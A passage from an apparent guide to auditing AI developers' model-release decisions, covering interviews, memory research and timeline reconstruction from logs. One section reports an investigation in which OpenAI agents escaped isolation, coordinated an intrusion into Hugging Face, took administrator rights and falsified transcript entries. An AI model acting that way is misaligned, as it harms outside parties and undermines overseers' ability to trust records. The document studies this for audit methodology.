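The trained group judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, and the untrained group 56.1%, which is little better than chance. The difference came from the liars, who contradicted the evidence more often with trained interviewers because they didn't know what evidence those interviewers had. Truth-tellers' accounts fitted the evidence about equally well with either group. In a related study, 30 Swedish detectives with an average of almost 22 years in the police questioned suspects in their own way and were right 56.7% of the time, so experience was no substitute for the method.

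These impressive results come from a single experiment, and moving the evidence to the end achieves less on its own. When the same researchers showed recorded interviews to students, the students judged 60.9% of suspects correctly if the interviewer revealed the evidence late and 42.2% if the interviewer revealed it early. Much of the trainees' success probably came from planning their questions around the evidence and knowing what to look for in the answers.

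A more basic difference is that the shop suspects knew whether they had taken the money, whereas a manager who contradicts a log may be lying, but may also have forgotten or confused this model with the next. Even the trained interviewers wrongly judged about 15% of the truth-tellers to be lying. An auditor should therefore disclose evidence late to get an account that the evidence has not yet shaped, rather than to judge who looks dishonest.

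Suppose a laboratory's calendar shows that the managers' call ran from 4:00 to 4:30 p.m., and a log shows that the test run finished at 4:40. Asked to describe the call in his own words, a manager recalls that they went through the final score. The auditor asks who presented it, in what form, and whether the testing was complete by then. The auditor shows him the log only after he has answered. He might reply that a tester had phoned in a partial result, which would explain the discrepancy, although the managers would still not have had the final score. If he had seen the log first, he could have mentioned the partial result at once, and nobody could have told whether he remembered it or had just thought of it. The auditor writes down both versions and looks for evidence of the phone call. If two people's accounts still conflict, the auditor should interview each of them again and let them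 respond to what the other remembers, without naming the source if possible.

Holding evidence back works less well in a company than in a police station. The auditor usually got the log from the company, so somebody there knows about it and may tell the managers. The auditor should never bluff about evidence or deny having any, and need only say at the start that some documents may come up later.

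### Questions for the 18-task case

The following sequence applies to the managers, except for the third question, which is for the testers.

1. "Tell me everything you remember about how you came to clear this model, starting from when you first heard it was ready." This tests consideration. The auditor notes whether the score and the limit come up without prompting.
2. "What did you know about the test results when the call began, and how did you find out?" This also tests consideration. If the answer is a message or a slide, the auditor can look for it.
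3. "How many times did you run the tests on this model, and what did you count as a success?" This tests consistency, which could turn on an earlier run or on how the testers counted refusals.
4. "What did anyone say in favour of waiting?" This tests consideration. People who discussed a result properly can usually recall some doubt about it, even one they dismissed.
5. "What score would have stopped you?" This tests reliance.
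6. "When did a test result last make you delay or refuse a model?" This tests reliance through something that actually happened.
7. "The test run finished ten minutes after your call ended. How does that fit with what you remember?" This tests consideration, and the auditor asks it last, with the log on the table.

The auditor should ask each manager the fifth question separately, before anyone has brought out the framework. "Twenty" is the correct answer, but a manager who reread the framework the night before will give it too, so it proves little. A manager who says "about thirty" either didn't have the limit in mind or has forgotten it since. One who says there was no particular number, and that it would have depended on which tasks the model solved, may have thought hard about the results without relying on the criterion. If three managers give three different numbers, they probably didn't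 agree on the limit during the call.

A useful follow-up is to ask about a score just past the limit: "And if it had solved 21, with two of those doubtful?" Some people who would firmly refuse a model that solved 35 tasks will start to explain why 21 might have been acceptable. Even so, a hypothetical refusal is easy to claim, and people may sincerely misjudge what they would have done. The sixth question usually provides stronger evidence because the auditor can check the answer. If a manager says that they held back a model in March, the auditor can check the date and the model, and can probably find colleagues who were annoyed by the decision.

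### Why employees hold back, and what helps

All of this assumes people are willing to talk. Homewood and colleagues describe several reasons why employees may withhold or alter what they tell a reviewer. Some fear retaliation from managers or peers, others believe speaking up will change nothing, and well-paid staff may not want to risk their income. A whole team may also keep quiet together. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when they stood to share a reward, and suggest that deploying a model, or a rise in the company's market value, could act as such a reward. Employees who own shares would benefit from both.

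Legal worries can also make people guarded. An employee with a confidentiality agreement may fear that answering an outsider's questions would breach it. The company has reason to be cautious too, because evidence that staff knew of a possible harm and did nothing could help someone prove negligence in court. A manager who gives short answers on a lawyer's advice may seem evasive even with nothing to hide.

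Homewood and colleagues propose remedies including anonymous surveys, credibly anonymous private interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and clear instructions from management about what staff may and should tell the reviewer. The instructions are the easiest to provide. Before the first interview, the company can write to everyone on the interview list to say that speaking to the auditor doesn't breach their confidentiality agreement and that nobody may punish them for it. This addresses the fear of breaking a contract, but it won't reassure someone who distrusts the people who signed the letter.

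Anonymity protects a source better when more people could have known the fact in question. In a testing team of thirty, the auditor can use an anonymous survey to ask whether anyone has seen a manager ignore a result, and the answers are hard to trace. If only four managers were on a call, almost any detail about it identifies the person who supplied it. In that case the auditor can promise not to quote anyone and use what they say only to find messages or logs to cite instead. If no such records exist, the auditor may be left with an important statement that cannot go into the report without exposing its source. Anonymous surveys also prevent the auditor from asking respondents how they knew what they reported.

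Whistleblower laws mostly give employees a remedy after their employer has retaliated. They don't prevent resentment from colleagues or a fall in the value of employees' shares when a release is delayed. Laws also differ in which disclosures they protect, and one that covers reports to a regulator may not cover a conversation with an auditor the company hired. The auditor should find out which laws apply before telling interviewees that they are protected.

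Two other measures can help or hinder an audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest paying bonuses for compliance and penalising breaches, but a bonus that depends on a clean audit gives staff another reason to hide a breach. They also note that in many places legal privilege can protect what people say to a law firm conducting the review. This may make a nervous manager more candid, but the privilege normally belongs to the company, which could later use it to keep the interview notes from a regulator.

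Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management. A tester who thinks complaining inside the company would achieve nothing may be relieved when an outsider asks, provided the tester's manager isn't in the room.

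## How accurate after-the-fact accounts of decisions are

An interviewee who wants to help can still be wrong. It is easier to estimate how often this happens for some parts of an account than for others. The evidence comes from studies of chief executives, students, shoppers and mock witnesses. Of these groups, chief executives are the most similar to an AI company's managers.

### Chief executives on their own past strategies

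In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies. Two years later, he asked them what their strategies had been when they first answered. Golden had validated the earlier accounts, and 58% of the later ones disagreed with them.

These executives were describing their own firms, which few people could have known better. Golden thought the errors were systematic and came from faulty memory or a wish to show the past in a good light. Systematic errors are a particular problem for an auditor who questions several people. Random errors tend to cancel out, but if three managers all remember their company as more careful than it was, their accounts will agree on the same mistake.

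Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined Golden's study and were less pessimistic, concluding that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure is reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives the same answer when nothing has changed. "Strategy" is a broad term, and a chief executive classifying the same strategy twice in one week might choose different labels. Part of the 58% could therefore come from the difficulty of the question rather than forgetting. Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that Miller and colleagues had not fully represented important aspects of his study and had compared it inappropriately with other studies.

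Golden's finding is stronger because the first answers were validated, which makes carelessness in those answers an unlikely explanation for so much disagreement. But 58% is the failure rate for one kind of question, and an auditor can't apply it to a question such as who was on a call. It does suggest that asking a manager whether the laboratory "took a cautious approach" last year would be of little use, since that question is about as broad as one about strategy. People also seem to misremember their feelings and attitudes. In another study, employees of a company that was cutting jobs recalled having felt more committed to it than they had reported at the time.

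The reanalysis supports asking narrower questions with definite answers. It doesn't establish how accurately managers would answer narrow questions about a model's test results.

### Knowing how it turned out

By the time an auditor arrives, the managers usually know whether the model caused any trouble, so their accounts may be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that started research on this bias.

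Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short passage on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated how likely each of four outcomes was. Four other groups estimated the same likelihoods after reading the passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. On average, students who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, and those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In every one, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

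Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkas had won. Likewise, a manager may remember one worrying test as the main subject of a call because that test later turned out to matter.

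In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people also overestimated what others had known at the time, so the bias can affect the auditor as well as the managers. In the 18-task case, everyone involved, including the auditor, may come to feel that 18 was worryingly close to the limit if the model later deletes a colleague's files, but comfortable if it causes no trouble.

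Later research suggests that the bias is common but fairly small. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 (about 0.35 standard deviations) between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. They also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the length of a river. This is mildly encouraging for an audit. However, the effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, so asking a manager to set the outcome aside will probably achieve little. It would be better to have someone who doesn't know the outcome read the test results and judge how alarming they looked.

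Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The successful one, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12.

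It is also unclear how far hindsight bias extends to people's own work. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* summarises a survey of 351 researchers presenting their results at conferences, which Blank, Kieslich and colleagues reported in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (2026). If hindsight had distorted the researchers' expectations, those who had written down their predictions in advance should have found their results more surprising than the others. The two groups gave similar answers. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. But they asked how expected the results seemed, and did not compare anyone's memory with an earlier estimate.

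*Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2025) describes research in which people remembered their earlier estimates as more accurate than they had been, even when they had since learned only about other objects of the same kind. A manager who has seen similar models do dangerous things may therefore remember having been more worried about an earlier model than they were, even if nobody tested that model again. This effect may matter more in AI companies than elsewhere, because managers there see results from new models every few months.

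### Explaining one's own choices

Hindsight bias affects what people think they expected. Researchers have argued for longer, and more fiercely, about whether people know why they chose as they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed a range of experiments and argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their view, people who explain a choice usually infer a plausible cause, much as an observer would.

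PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* recounts their best-known example, in which the researchers asked passers-by in a shopping mall to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, safety frameworks create a problem for auditors by supplying a plausible explanation in advance. A manager who cleared a model mainly because a launch was due may sincerely say they cleared it because it scored below the limit, since that is what the decision was supposed to depend on. A manager who did rely on the limit would give the same explanation.

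Other psychologists objected strongly. Some argued that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies had used the wrong statistical tests. When these critics reanalysed one of the experiments, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their own reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the common reading of the stocking study as proof that introspection is untrustworthy, arguing that people who read it this way misunderstand what introspection is meant to observe.

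*The limits of introspection*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment in which people who took a pill tolerated electric shocks that were, on average, four times as strong as those a comparison group tolerated. Only three of the twelve people questioned connected the pill with their tolerance. A reader asked whether the people who noticed the effect might be enough to explain the difference between the groups. If the pill had strongly affected only those three, the other nine would have been right to report no effect.

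Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) checked individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

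Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. Most people explained the choice they hadn't made. Judges who didn't know which faces the experimenter had swapped rated these explanations as no less detailed, confident or emotional than explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had. A few gave what must have been their original reason, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn.

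Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall (2010) reports a similar result with jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They detected no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions, and reports that many participants miss the change even after accounting for inattention and lack of interest in the task.

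Clearing an AI model is very different from choosing between faces. Nothing depended on which face a participant preferred, and the typical explanation was only a few words long. A manager may have defended a view for half an hour and heard colleagues attack it, which should make the reasons easier to remember. The manager is also explaining a decision that really happened. The experiment therefore shows that a fluent, detailed and confident explanation can be false, but not that managers invent their reasons. It also gives the auditor a reason to describe the decision correctly. If the auditor mistakenly tells a manager that the team cleared the model for limited use only, the manager might explain sensibly why the limits were necessary.

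The most useful reply to Nisbett and Wilson came from the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can accurately report the information they were attending to if asked during the task or straight afterwards. Reports become less accurate as time passes. They are also less accurate when the question is very general or asks about a cause the person never had in mind, because people then infer an answer. On this view, the shoppers didn't mention the position of the stockings because they had never thought about it.

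By Ericsson and Simon's argument, it is better to ask a manager "What were you looking at when you agreed to clear the model?" than "Why did you clear it?", because the manager may have attended to what the first question covers but may answer the second with a theory. Better wording won't make up for a six-month delay, but evaluators who work inside a company could ask each manager the first question as soon as a call ends.

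### When colleagues compare notes

Managers who cleared a model together have probably talked about it since. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, tested how discussing an event affects people's memory of it. They showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, each with details the other lacked. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen, while a control group did not, and everyone took a memory test alone. Of the witnesses who had talked, 71% mistakenly recalled details they had picked up from the discussion. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than those aged 18 to 30.

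The 71% is a share of the witnesses, not of the details each one recalled. The borrowed details did appear in the partner's video, but the witnesses were wrong about having seen them themselves. That may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what happened, and talking can also bring back accurate memories. But an auditor testing whether decision-makers considered the evidence needs to know what each of them had in front of them at the time. A manager who recalls the score appearing on the screen may have learned about it from a colleague a week later.

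The Association for Psychological Science's *When Eyewitnesses Talk, Justice Is Distorted* describes a review by Daniel Wright and colleagues of when people adopt someone else's memory. People are influenced by how confident the other person seems, how expert they believe that person to be, and what they would lose by disagreeing. In an AI company, all three factors may lead colleagues to adopt the head of research's memory. If the head of research says over lunch that the team went through the results carefully, some of the team may soon remember doing so, whether or not they did.

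Psychologists at Goldsmiths, University of London, warn that police can mistake agreement produced by conversations between witnesses for corroboration. An auditor who hears the same story from three managers may likewise have three independent accounts or one shared account. A good way to check is to ask each manager about something only they could know, such as a message they received before the call or a question they asked during it. Access times can also help. If the call's log shows that a manager joined after the first ten minutes, any vivid memory they have of those minutes must have come from somebody else.

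Some disagreement between accounts is a good sign. Three people recalling the same call months later would normally differ on small points, so an auditor should be more suspicious if they all use the same phrase.

### Lies and honest mistakes

None of these errors involves lying. Some managers will also lie, and research gives auditors little reason to expect that they can detect it from a manager's manner. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would usually give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

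The people in these studies had less to go on than an auditor would. They typically watched strangers talk for less than a minute each and had no facts to check the statements against. But professional experience doesn't seem to help. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that experienced judges were no better at detecting lies than inexperienced ones, and that individuals differed little in this ability.

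*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011) discusses one explanation, that people have a false picture of how liars behave. They expect liars to fidget and look away, but many nervous people do this when telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers look more deceptive when they have a strong reason to want to be believed. A manager whose job may depend on the audit has such a reason, whether or not the account is true. Bond and DePaulo also found that people tend to regard those they are talking with as honest, so a friendly interviewer may believe a false account.

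An auditor's suspicions will be wrong more often if most interviewees are honest. In most of these experiments, half of the statements were lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines what that proportion implies for the results. Suppose that two of 20 managers are lying and that the auditor does as well as the average participant. The auditor would suspect about one of the two liars and about seven of the 18 honest managers, so about seven of every eight suspicions would be wrong. These rates might change if the auditor expected fewer lies, but they would have to change a great deal for the suspicions to be useful.

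The trained Swedish interviewers succeeded by a different method, comparing accounts with evidence. In an audit, however, an account can also conflict with the evidence because of an honest mistake. Golden had his chief executives' earlier answers but still could not tell whether they had forgotten their past strategies or were making them sound better.

To show that a manager lied, an auditor needs evidence of what he believed. Suppose a manager recalls discussing the final score on a call that ended before the test did. If he also wrote to a colleague an hour before the interview, "We never had the final score," an honest mistake is much harder to believe. Without such evidence, the auditor should describe the conflict and make no claim about honesty. This is fairer to the manager and keeps the auditor's attention on the decision, since the managers may have made it without considering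 the test results even if everyone involved is now trying to tell the truth.

### What to trust an interviewee about

This research suggests that an auditor should give most weight to what interviewees say about what happened and who attended, less to what they say about the information they saw, and least to the reasons they give. This ranking is an inference, since no study described here compared all three directly and none examined AI evaluation decisions. Managers at AI companies might give more accurate accounts than the people in the experiments because they work with explicit limits and scores, which may be easier to recall than a strategy. Or their accounts might be less accurate because they approve many similar models and may confuse them.

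Accounts of events and attendance are the most reliable because people experience these directly and others can often confirm them. In research on cognitive interviews, witnesses reported such details fairly accurately, though most had seen the event recently. A manager will probably remember whether there was a call, who led it, and whether it ended in an argument. Memory is less reliable for exact times, the order of events, and anything that happened on most of the team's calls. Someone who usually joins the Tuesday call may remember being on one they missed.

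What a manager saw before a decision is harder to establish, because the manager has to remember when they saw the information as well as what it was. A manager may remember a chart accurately but be wrong about having seen it before the decision. They may have read the report the next morning, heard the score from a colleague, or seen a similar chart for another model. The auditor should ask what form the information took and who sent it, and give the answer more weight if it includes something that wasn't available later, such as an early score that the testers then corrected.

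Reasons come last because nearly everything described above can distort them. Managers may infer them, adopt them from colleagues, or adjust them to fit what happened next, without intending to mislead. But a reason spoken aloud during the call is also an event that other people may have heard. If two managers who have not compared notes both recall a third saying, "Eighteen, so we're under the limit," the auditor has some evidence of what the group discussed, though not of the third manager's private motive.

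In the 18-task case, consistency depends least on memory. A tester's recollection of an earlier run is useful only for finding the log that would confirm it.

Interviews can help a good deal in establishing whether the managers considered the evidence, because that depends on who attended and what they saw. Suppose one manager recalls asking why the model had failed a particular task, and the tester separately recalls having to look up the answer. Their accounts support each other in a way that two general assurances of a careful discussion would not. They could still be remembering a discussion of a different model, so the auditor should ask which task it was.

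Whether managers relied on an evaluation depends on their reasons for approving the model and on what they would have done if its score had been higher. If an auditor has only the managers' word that they would have refused the model, the auditor should report this as their belief and leave the reliance claim unproven. A manager's memory of refusing an earlier model is stronger evidence because it concerns a past event, not a prediction.

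## Rebuilding the decision from digital traces

Trace evidence is the data that ordinary work leaves behind, such as test logs, calendar entries and messages. Workplace software records this data automatically, including much of what people tend to misremember, such as exact times and the order of events. Its main advantage is that people rarely create it with an auditor in mind, but for the same reason it seldom includes explanations.

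Gomez and colleagues list test results, logs, monitoring systems and source code as material that an AI developer's internal auditors might examine. They note that this access makes an audit more reliable but increases the risk of a leak, and they discuss precautions such as a sealed working environment and time limits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors should also get governance records and interviews with staff. Both papers are proposals, and most practical experience with digital traces comes from accident investigation and litigation.

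### What an AI company's work leaves behind

Most traces can date an event or connect it to an account. Each also leaves an obvious question open.

| Trace | What it can date | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation log | The start and end of a test run | The model, the settings, the score and the account that started the run | Whether anyone looked at the score |
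| Checkpoint identifier | Nothing by itself | The exact saved version of the model | Which instructions and tools the model had |
| Code history | Each change to the test tasks or the grading program | The account that made the change | Why someone made it, unless they left a comment |
| Dashboard views | When an account opened the page of results | The account | Whether its owner read the page |
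| Calendar | When a meeting was due to start | The people invited | Whether they came, and what they discussed |
| Messages | When someone sent a remark or a file | The sender and recipients | What people said aloud |
| Drafts of the model's safety report | When a sentence first appeared or changed | The account that edited it | Whether the decision-makers saw that draft |
| Access switch | When staff could first use the model | The account that changed the setting | Who told that person to change it |

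A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. A developer may save many, so "the model" in a message could mean any of several files. A good checkpoint identifier is a string of characters calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if a single number in the model changes. If the string in the test log matches the one in the access system, the laboratory tested the same model that it gave to its staff. If not, the score may belong to another model, and the auditor has to settle that before asking anything else. A label such as "latest" is not a good identifier, because it refers to a new file every time someone saves a checkpoint.

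Drafts of the safety report are easy to overlook, but they can reveal things that nobody is likely to volunteer in an interview. For example, the document's history might show that someone wrote "the model does not reach the threshold" three hours before the test finished. The writer may only have copied the sentence from the previous model's report, meaning to correct it if necessary, but the auditor would want to ask about it.

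The access switch is the best place to start because it records the decision's effect. Unless an engineer acted without permission, someone had approved the model by the time its status changed.

### Building the timeline

The auditor works backwards from the access switch and enters each event with the system that recorded it and the precision of that system's clock. All the times then have to be converted to one time zone. Test servers often use Coordinated Universal Time, while calendars show local office time. In July, a run that ended at 14:10 on the server's clock ended at 7:10 a.m. in California. An auditor who missed this could conclude that managers had approved a model before anyone had tested it. The auditor should keep the original entries beside the converted ones so that others can check the conversion.

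In one version of the 18-task case, the test finishes before the call and staff get access the same afternoon. The laboratory's systems supply the following timeline, with all times converted.

| Time | Event | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | The test run ends with 18 of 40 tasks solved. | Evaluation log |
| 14:25 | Two of the four managers open the results. | Dashboard views |
| 15:00 | The managers' call begins. | Calendar and call log |
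| 15:40 | Staff get access to the model. | Access switch |
| 18:00 | A re-grading of the same answers raises the score to 21. | Evaluation log and code history |

None of these entries records the decision itself. The managers probably made it on the call, and almost certainly before 15:40. But a message at 14:50 telling an engineer to get the access ready would suggest that somebody had already decided. The auditor should look for such messages between 14:10 and 15:40, and for the one that told the engineer to go ahead.

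The next step is to work out who could have known what before the decision. Traces are much better evidence of this than of what people actually knew. No manager could have known the final score before 14:10, though some might have watched partial results while the test was running. Two managers then had access to the score for 35 minutes before the call. The log has no entry for the other two. They may have gone into the call without the score, but a colleague may also have sent them a screenshot, read the number out or shared a screen.

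The timeline supports the claim that two managers opened the results before the call, but not that the other two decided without knowing the results. The auditor can search for a message containing the score, check whether the call software recorded any screen sharing, and then ask the other two managers how they learned the result.

A follow-up would be the most convincing evidence that either of the two managers who did open the page had considered the results. If one of them wrote to a tester at 14:33 to ask why the model had failed task 31, that manager had read at least part of the results and thought about them.

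### A score that changed after the decision

The managers' decision has to be judged for consistency with the 20-task limit using the results available at the time. At 15:00, the only result was 18 tasks solved, and a score of 21 was not calculated until three hours later. By the evening, the laboratory's records look like evidence of a breach because they show the score of 21 and staff using the model since 15:40.

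The managers could learn how many tasks the model had solved only through the grading, which gave them 18. The model's answers were the same at 15:00 as at 18:00, when they were re-graded, so in a sense it had solved 21 tasks all along and the grading program had missed three. That is a fair criticism of the test, and it may also be a reason to distrust the laboratory's other scores.

The auditor still has to find out whether anyone knew about the fault before the call. The code history might show that a tester began correcting the grading program that morning. Or a tester might have written to the managers at 14:40 that three of the failures looked wrong. Then the managers would have had a reason to wait, and an auditor could fairly doubt whether they had considered the results properly. If the laboratory's testing instructions require a person to check every failed task before a score counts,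 then clearing the model at 15:00 breached them, even if the check would have confirmed the 18.

From 18:00, the laboratory had a new score of 21, which put this model over the limit. If access stayed open for a week after that, the auditor should treat this as a separate decision, or a failure to make one, and build a second timeline of who received the new score and when. Checking whether the score is correct requires repeating the test.

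### A door plug that nobody admitted opening

On January 5, 2024, a Boeing 737-9 operated by Alaska Airlines lost a door plug at about 14,800 feet, shortly after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

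The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) traces the fault to the factory. In September 2023, Boeing staff opened the plug so that a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace damaged rivets beside it. Under Boeing's rules, staff had to create a removal record, which would have listed the steps for reinstalling the bolts and required an inspection afterwards. Boeing searched all its record systems and found no sign that anyone had created one.

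The investigators used other evidence left by the work, including production records, entries in a system that staff used to follow up on unresolved problems, emails, text messages, photographs, timecards and logs of employees' badge scans at the aircraft. They also collected written statements and interviewed 17 people from Boeing's production line.

The NTSB used this evidence to work out when the plug was open. An entry in the tracking system at 7:00 on September 18 quoted the door manager as saying that a mechanic was opening the door. Entries showed the time they were typed, so the NTSB did not treat 7:00 as the moment of opening. Its firm evidence that the plug was open runs from 10:53 that morning until 17:09 the next day. Another passage of the same report gives 10:35, probably because somebody swapped two digits, which is a good reason to keep the original records. At about 18:39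 on September 19, an employee sent colleagues a photograph of the cabin that showed the plug closed and three of the bolt positions empty. Somebody had therefore closed the plug within the previous hour and a half, an interval the NTSB marked as undetermined.

The timeline also disproved an explanation from Boeing's senior vice president of quality, who had told journalists that the company knew its "move crew", the workers who prepare aircraft to leave the factory, had closed the plug. An employee had pulled it up with a strap on September 18, but it was still open the following afternoon. When investigators went through the dates with her at a public hearing, she agreed that the interviews had not identified who closed it.

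The NTSB never found out who opened the plug, who closed it, or why nobody created the record. None of the employees who gave statements said they knew. Security video might have shown who did the work, but Boeing kept it for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the plug was opened. Without knowing who opened the plug, investigators couldn't determine whether that person had enough training to understand why the record mattered.

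Even so, they could establish that Boeing staff had skipped a required procedure, that nobody inspected the closed plug, and that none of the staff allowed to close it were on duty when it was closed. An auditor of an AI company may likewise be able to establish a breach but not the reasons for it. One trace came close to showing what people had considered. The day before the plug was opened, an entry in the tracking system stated that a removal record had to be written before any removal. At least one person involved therefore had the rule in mind, but it still wasn't followed.

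The comparison has limits. A photograph can show whether a plug is open, but the only visible sign of managers' approval of a model is the setting of the access switch. A hired auditor also lacks the NTSB's legal powers to obtain evidence. Boeing keeps its production records for the life of an aircraft plus ten years, while an AI developer may have no duty to keep its test logs for even one year.

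### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation shows what outsiders can reconstruct from an AI company's internal data, although it examined software agents rather than managers.

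The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed in advance on seven questions, which excluded OpenAI's safeguards and how it had run its own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the investigators could describe the terms of their access and say whether important information was missing. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also questioned nine researchers, partly about the incident and partly about how OpenAI had put the data together.

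Those questions about the data mattered because the first set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI had supplied about 285, each a record of everything one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test the set, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, they found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. Nobody suggested that OpenAI had hidden the rest, which a sensible search had missed.

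OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier set. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the action that produced them and six more to a likely author. METR concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That estimate may be slightly high, since a sample of 100 could contain only one failure even if nearly 5% of the activity were missing, but it is a great improvement on 30%.

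The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. In about 139,000 such trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The large errors came where there were few known times. An auditor who reconstructs a timeline could test it the same way and report the error. In the 18-task case, an error of five minutes wouldn't matter, but an error of an hour could put the results after the call instead of before it.

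The data didn't cover every place where agents had communicated. Agents had falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, and although the investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, they could not rule out subtler ones. Agents might also have edited or deleted messages, because OpenAI copied the message board only after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The three investigators had far too much data to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. It made errors that they sometimes noticed late, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

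A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. This is one person's opinion, but METR did have less independence. It needed OpenAI's approval for what it published, whereas the NTSB stopped sharing new investigative information with Boeing after the company released some without permission. However, METR kept asking for broader data and got it, and it was unusually frank about what it couldn't check.

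METR could read the agents' reasoning because the agents had written it down as they worked, and this helped METR explain why they had joined the attack. The biggest difference for an auditor of human decisions is that managers on a call leave no comparable record.

### How traces mislead

A log records which account was used, which may not show who used it. Testing teams often start their runs from a shared account, and an executive's assistant may open documents for them. Some chat programs automatically load a page to display a preview, which can look like a visit. Logs can also miss people who were present. Boeing's badge logs placed the door manager and four colleagues at the aircraft on the morning the plug was opened, but employees did not usually scan their badges in the area where they normally worked, so other people could have been there without appearing in the log.

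Even when an account belongs to one person, a record that they opened a file does not establish that they read it. The entry at 14:25 shows that two managers' browsers loaded a page. If the software also recorded that one of them closed it after four seconds, that manager can have seen little more than the headline score. If the page stayed open for an hour, the manager may still not have read it, because people leave pages open while they do something else.

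People also create false records by mistake. In the Boeing case, a Spirit mechanic recorded that the damaged rivets had been replaced, but a Boeing inspector found that they had only been painted over. According to Spirit, the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another he was working on that day. A quality inspector later signed off the job after checking that every step had a signature, without looking at the aircraft. At an AI laboratory, a ticked box marked "results reviewed" could likewise mean only that somebody had checked that a report existed.

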